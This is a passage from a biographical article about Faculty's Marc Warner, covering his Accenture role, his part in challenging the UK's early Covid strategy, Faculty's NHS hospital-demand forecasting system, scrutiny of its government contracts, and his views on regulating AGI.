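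Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said she wanted Warner to help shape the company's technology strategy and attract talent. Accenture can't have bought Faculty for its headcount, because Accenture has about 784,000 employees and Faculty added roughly one for every 2,000 already there.

### Warner as Accenture's technology chief

Warner has remained chief executive of Faculty, although ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption* suggests that he left. He is also chief technology officer of Accenture and sits on its Global Management Committee. When the sale closed, he said that companies not built around AI faced "a difficult process of adaptation" and would need partners with technical expertise and the ability to work at scale.

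Warner was blunter at an online event in October 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *'Close to zero'*. He said the number of large companies or government processes truly reinvented around AI was "basically close to zero". He said most organisations had put AI into peripheral work such as marketing and meeting notes, and that changing the economics of an industry would mean using it in core processes, where mistakes are more serious. He compared these organisations to early factories that used electricity only for lighting, before anyone redesigned production around electric motors.

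By this standard, nearly all of Faculty's own projects must have fallen short too. They weren't necessarily failures, since a better demand forecast is useful even if the company around it stays the same. But the standard is much stricter than the one Warner used at the renaming in 2019, when he promised in a post to "make artificial intelligence (AI) real" and cited over 300 completed projects as evidence that Faculty was already doing so.

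Warner also called AI transformations "politics projects" and said that until recently he had thought of them as technology projects. He had probably changed only his emphasis, because in 2021 he had already told the New Statesman that a good model was useless unless the organisation adopted it. Accenture earns its revenue from helping companies reorganise, and it sponsored the event, so this view suits his employer. Greg Ulrich of Mastercard, who was on the same panel, agreed that the hard part was rethinking the work. He said that speeding up one step of an 80-step process just creates a backlog at the next.

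Asked who is responsible when an AI agent goes wrong, Warner said the business owner answers for its value, the technologist for whether it works, and the security chief for its security. He thought most organisations shouldn't worry much about blame yet and should give people credit for trying things, except after something critical such as a major security breach. He expected them to have little time to adjust. He said that, by Accenture's calculations, the pace of AI would show no sign of slowing until close to 2030, and energy shortages in the West might start to hold it back in the early 2030s.

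## Public roles, work for government and the scrutiny it drew

On 16 May 2019, almost seven years before Warner became Accenture's technology chief, ministers named him to the AI Council, a committee of 22 people from industry, universities and public bodies. The government's announcement, *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, also lists Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The council had no decision-making power. Its official page, *AI Council*, describes a "non-statutory" committee that advised ministers on AI policy, encouraged businesses to adopt AI and worked on public understanding of it. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers.

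The ministers for business and for digital affairs confirmed the AI Council's members, according to the official page, so Warner's recent SXSW London biography overstates the council's standing by calling it the Prime Minister's AI Council. Warner was still attending in April 2023, according to its minutes (AI Council, 2023). The council last met on 21 June that year, and the government said it would invite members to continue as individual advisers.

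The evidence for Warner's other roles comes from Warner himself or from short biographies. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Warner (2023) wrote that he had been a member of the government's Digital Economy Advisory Group, but he gave no dates and did not describe its work. He also sat on the Court of Imperial College London, which he described as the college's advisory board. According to a Ditchley Foundation biography, he attended the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

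None of these positions gave him any formal power. He came closest to a major government decision in March 2020, as a contractor.

### The challenge to the herd immunity plan

In February 2020, soon after Britain's first Covid case, Faculty started work for NHSX, the unit then in charge of the health service's technology. According to Warner, the company had competed for the contract in December 2019, won it in January and signed it on 13 February. On 3 March he offered NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, more help because of Covid. Faculty then put its four most senior technical people on the pandemic full time, and Warner worked on little else from 9 March until mid-July. Faculty was already working for the NHS when, according to the New Statesman, Downing Street enlisted it in March.

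The official plan was to slow the epidemic, protect the old and vulnerable, and push the peak into the summer. Dominic Cummings, who was the prime minister's chief adviser when the plan was made, explained the reasoning to MPs in May 2021 (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2021). Officials assumed that there would be no vaccine in 2020 and that the British public would not accept a lockdown. They also thought that suppressing the virus completely would only cause a second peak in winter, when hospitals are busiest. That left a choice between a single peak with herd immunity by September and a later peak with herd immunity by January. Herd immunity means that enough people are immune that the virus can no longer spread easily.

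Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said on 15 March that herd immunity was not part of the plan. Cummings told MPs that Hancock was wrong, though he accepted that nobody had wanted it. Warner, more carefully, called herd immunity a "natural and implied consequence" of the strategy, given what officials had ruled out.

On Saturday 7 March, Warner spoke to Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and began a set of slides, initially to brief his own team. The slides compared at least 200,000 expected hospital patients with about 100,000 NHS beds and concluded that the peak would completely overwhelm the health service. The comparison is rough because patients don't all arrive at once and most beds are already occupied, but the gap was large enough to be alarming. The slides also questioned the expected wait for a vaccine. If one arrived much sooner, the country could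 hold the virus down until then and might avoid the winter peak officials feared. Mass vaccination began on 8 December 2020.

Officials also underestimated how fast cases were growing. Warner recalled briefing papers in which cases doubled every six or seven days, when the data showed two or three. Over two weeks, cases grow about fourfold if they double every six and a half days, but nearly fiftyfold if they double every two and a half. This explains how officials could think they had until June when they had only weeks.

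### From the slides to the lockdown

According to Cummings, someone came to him on 7 March, said the plan "could easily be mad" and asked whether to start on a plan B. The New Statesman attributed these words to Marc Warner. The transcript is less clear, because Cummings had just mentioned both brothers and then said only "he". The sentence before is about Marc, which supports the magazine's reading. But Cummings also said the man had been in various meetings about the official plan, which fits Ben, who had been attending SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, for Downing Street. In his statement, Marc Warner didn't mention a conversation with Cummings that day, but wrote that he shared the slides with Gould and Ben over the weekend, and probably with Cummings then or soon after.

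A few days later, the brothers discussed how every scenario the government had modelled would far exceed what the NHS could handle. Marc thinks Ben then called the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and asked him to model scenarios that the health service could manage. That week Marc sat in on a briefing for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, as "the data expert". He said nothing, but left thinking that nobody had explained to Johnson what the strategy depended on.

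On the evening of Thursday 12 March, the Warners met Cummings and, in Cummings's words, hit "the total panic button". Ben spoke to Vallance the next day, and Vallance replied that he was extremely concerned too. At 8:09 pm that day, Cummings photographed a rough plan B on a whiteboard in the prime minister's study. He told MPs that he was there with Ben Warner and the prime minister's private secretary. The New Statesman reports that Marc was at the whiteboard too, but Cummings didn't name him in that scene. Marc claims that the plan on the board grew out of alternatives he had been exploring that week.

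Marc was in the study the next morning, Saturday 14 March, when Ben and Cummings took Johnson through the graphs. The plan was to act fast to get the virus under control, manage any later waves, and spend heavily on vaccines, drugs and testing. Marc had come in case Johnson had questions about the data, but Johnson had none, and Marc "said almost nothing". He left expecting the strategy to change.

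The change took nine days. Cummings told Johnson in a message on 15 March that Vallance supported the new plan, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The government first advised people to avoid non-essential contact, then closed schools, then pubs and restaurants, and announced the lockdown on 23 March. Cummings said the delay occurred because no lockdown plan existed and officials had to improvise one.

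Warner wrote that Cummings's account of the Saturday meeting matched his own memory. This is weak confirmation, because Cummings's testimony had been public for at least a year and a half. Warner also had no notes of the meeting and had deleted his WhatsApp messages, which he attributed to clients' rules on handling information. The slides and whiteboard photographs are better evidence because they date from those days.

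The Inquiry's findings support the main point of the challenge. Locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. That earlier lockdown would have begun on 16 March, two days after the meeting in the study. The Inquiry also rejected the criticism that the governments of the UK were wrong to lock down at all. It found that containment had failed by 12 March and that the scientific experts didn't advise a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread, Pym reported in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. Vallance told the Inquiry that scientists had been wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable summer wave, according to BBC News.

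Warner's part in the change is harder to judge. Cummings told MPs that thousands more people would have died without him, and that as prime minister he would have put Warner in charge of the whole response. But Cummings had worked with Warner before the pandemic and had been a client of his company. He also said that the mathematician Timothy Gowers and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had given him the confidence to act, and a senior official, Helen MacNamara, walked in on the Friday night having reached the same conclusion. Because so many people reached it in the same week, the plan would probably have changed without Warner, though perhaps some days later, and even a short delay leads to many more deaths when cases double every two or three days.

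### The NHS early warning system

Most of Faculty's pandemic work was less dramatic. It began with collecting data from across the health service, alongside Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, and agreeing on what the numbers meant. Warner gave the example of a patient who enters intensive care at 11 pm, after the day's rounds. Hospitals could reasonably count that patient on that day or the next, but anyone reading the total needed to know which day they used.

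The early warning system came out of this work. Every day it forecast Covid admissions and the beds they would need, up to three weeks ahead, for each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), for regions and for England as a whole. Its inputs included past admissions, positive tests and calls to 111, the NHS advice line. It also used Apple and Google data on how much people were moving around, according to Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*.

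Faculty described the method in *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study for the trade association techUK. The system used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates each trust's trend partly from its own figures and partly from those of nearby trusts. If admissions rise at three neighbouring trusts but not at a fourth, the model slightly raises its forecast for the fourth and slightly lowers its forecasts for the other three. This helps most where a trust has few patients and its own figures are erratic.

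Each forecast came with a range and a breakdown of how much each input had influenced it. Warner said the breakdown mattered because a rise in infections in the community may call for local restrictions, while a rise inside a hospital calls for better hygiene. About 1,000 NHS staff used the forecasts. Managers used them to decide when to move patients, where to send ventilators and oxygen, and when they could safely restart routine operations.

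Warner told the Inquiry that the system gave these staff "millions of accurate individual predictions". The case study mentions 500 forecasts a day, so he must have been counting each day of each three-week forecast separately. That makes about 10,500 predictions a day, or a million in a little over three months. The total is plausible, but the accuracy of the predictions is harder to check. Users could compare old forecasts with what had happened, but the case study gives no error rate. It includes praise from two senior NHS officials, in quotations that Faculty collected for it. Faculty and NHS England shared a health industry award for the system in March 2022.

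*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* provides a proper test of other models and shows how hard the task was. It covers forecasts for nearly 130 English trusts on 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021, and compares each model with a simple forecast that nothing would change. The best model, an average of three others, had 29% less error than the simple forecast at seven days and 24% less at fourteen. It was also overconfident, as its 90% ranges at fourteen days contained the true number only 76% of the time.

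One of the three models relied on predictions of future cases, and at fourteen days it did worse than assuming no change. When the researchers later gave it the true case numbers, its error fell by 38%. Faculty's system forecast a week further ahead, so many of the patients it had to predict had not yet caught the virus. It may have been more accurate than these models because it had more data, but its three-week ranges must have been wide if they reflected the real uncertainty. Such a forecast could still help a manager decide whether to reopen an operating theatre.

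Warner wrote in his statement that Faculty would no longer work with the central NHS organisation on the system. He regretted that the health service had not made the system permanent to track flu and future pandemics.

### Links to Cummings and the contracts

Faculty's government contracts drew attention because of its staff's links to Cummings and Vote Leave. Cummings directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit in the 2016 referendum, and Faculty's data scientists had built political models for it. Ben Warner designed the campaign's data and marketing strategy, according to his profile at the London School of Economics, and Cummings brought him into Downing Street after the December 2019 election. The New Statesman reported in 2021 that Cummings's private consultancy had paid Faculty £260,000 over two years for work that had not been explained, and that Faculty had won more than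 a dozen government contracts since 2018.

Warner denied that the connection had brought favours. He told the magazine that Faculty had worked with government long before Johnson became prime minister, and that he had joined the AI Council under Theresa May. He said that government work paid less than private work and drew more scrutiny, and that critics should separate facts from opinions. In his statement to the Inquiry, he dated the company's first NHS project to March 2015 and its first government work to 2016. He added that civil service policy didn't treat his relationship to Ben as a conflict of interest, but that he had disclosed it anyway, informally at the start and formally on 1 April 2020.

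These dates show that Faculty didn't owe its start in government to Johnson or Cummings, but they are little help in judging contracts awarded after July 2019, when Cummings entered Downing Street. The stronger defence of the NHSX contract is that Faculty won it in open competition, before anyone in Britain was planning for a lockdown. But that competition was for "capability building" in AI, and the pandemic work went ahead under the same contract, so the NHS never tested whether another company would have done it better. In an emergency it makes sense to use a supplier already under contract, and a new competition in March 2020 would have wasted weeks.

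Cummings's company paid the £260,000 to Faculty, so it could not have been a payment for influence and is weaker evidence of favouritism than it may look. It does show that the two had a business relationship, but outsiders cannot judge how close it was without an explanation of the work.

Warner's access to the prime minister raises a harder question, because he ran a company that sold services to the state. By his own account, he attended two small meetings with the prime minister at Cummings's request and was sent no agenda or minutes. He thought he might also have been at one cabinet meeting. His knowledge of the NHS data was a good reason to invite him, and his advice on this occasion was sound. But a government that invites contractors in this way has little protection if the next one is wrong or has something to sell.

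Warner blamed the government's early failures more on its systems than on individuals. He wanted higher pay for civil servants, easier removal of poor performers and better procurement rules. He also argued that the state needed trusted relationships with very capable suppliers. Faculty would have gained from such relationships, though complaints about government procurement are also common among people who don't sell to the government.

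### Views on AI safety

In June 2023, Warner argued for regulating two kinds of AI differently, in BBC News' *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*. He thought governments could regulate narrow AI, which does a specific job such as translating text or looking for cancer in a scan, like any existing technology. He wanted separate rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is meant to be at least as smart as a human at essentially every task. These would include strong transparency and audit requirements and more built-in safety technology.

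He argued that humans dominate the planet mainly because of their intelligence, and that nobody could give "a good scientific justification" for why building something smarter should be safe. He didn't claim that disaster was certain. At the very least, he said, there should be strong limits on the computing power developers can put into such systems, and governments might one day ban algorithms above a certain size. He insisted that governments, not technology companies, should make this decision. He had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

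Some critics say that worrying about AGI distracts from present harms, such as biased recruitment software. Warner compared this to asking whether he wanted cars or aeroplanes to be safe, and said he wanted both. Others feared that regulation would drive investors away from Britain. He replied that AI would have to be safe before anyone could get value from it, just as an aeroplane needs working engines. This second answer is less convincing for AGI, because a company can profit from a system for years before its most serious risks appear.

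The two kinds are also hard to tell apart. A general chatbot can do a narrow task such as translating a letter, and a definition based on what a system is meant to be depends heavily on how its developer describes it. Regulators can measure computing power, so a limit on it avoids this problem, although computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

Warner's proposals would have put the heaviest rules on the largest developers and left most of Faculty's own products under ordinary rules. But they also went at least partly against his commercial interest. Faculty told the BBC that it was OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use ChatGPT and other OpenAI products safely, so a ban on larger models would have limited what Faculty could offer them.

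That November he named his approach in a Gresham College lecture, *Human-led AI*, which called for human control and supervision of AI systems. His SXSW London biography, which dates from after the Accenture sale, describes Faculty as working with OpenAI and Anthropic to make sure that their latest models are "safe, human-led and explainable". This work gives Faculty a close view of the systems that worry Warner most, but it also makes clients of two companies he wanted governments to restrain. A safety tester that depends on a developer for business has a reason to go easy on it. Publishing the tests and their results would let outsiders check whether the testing was rigorous.
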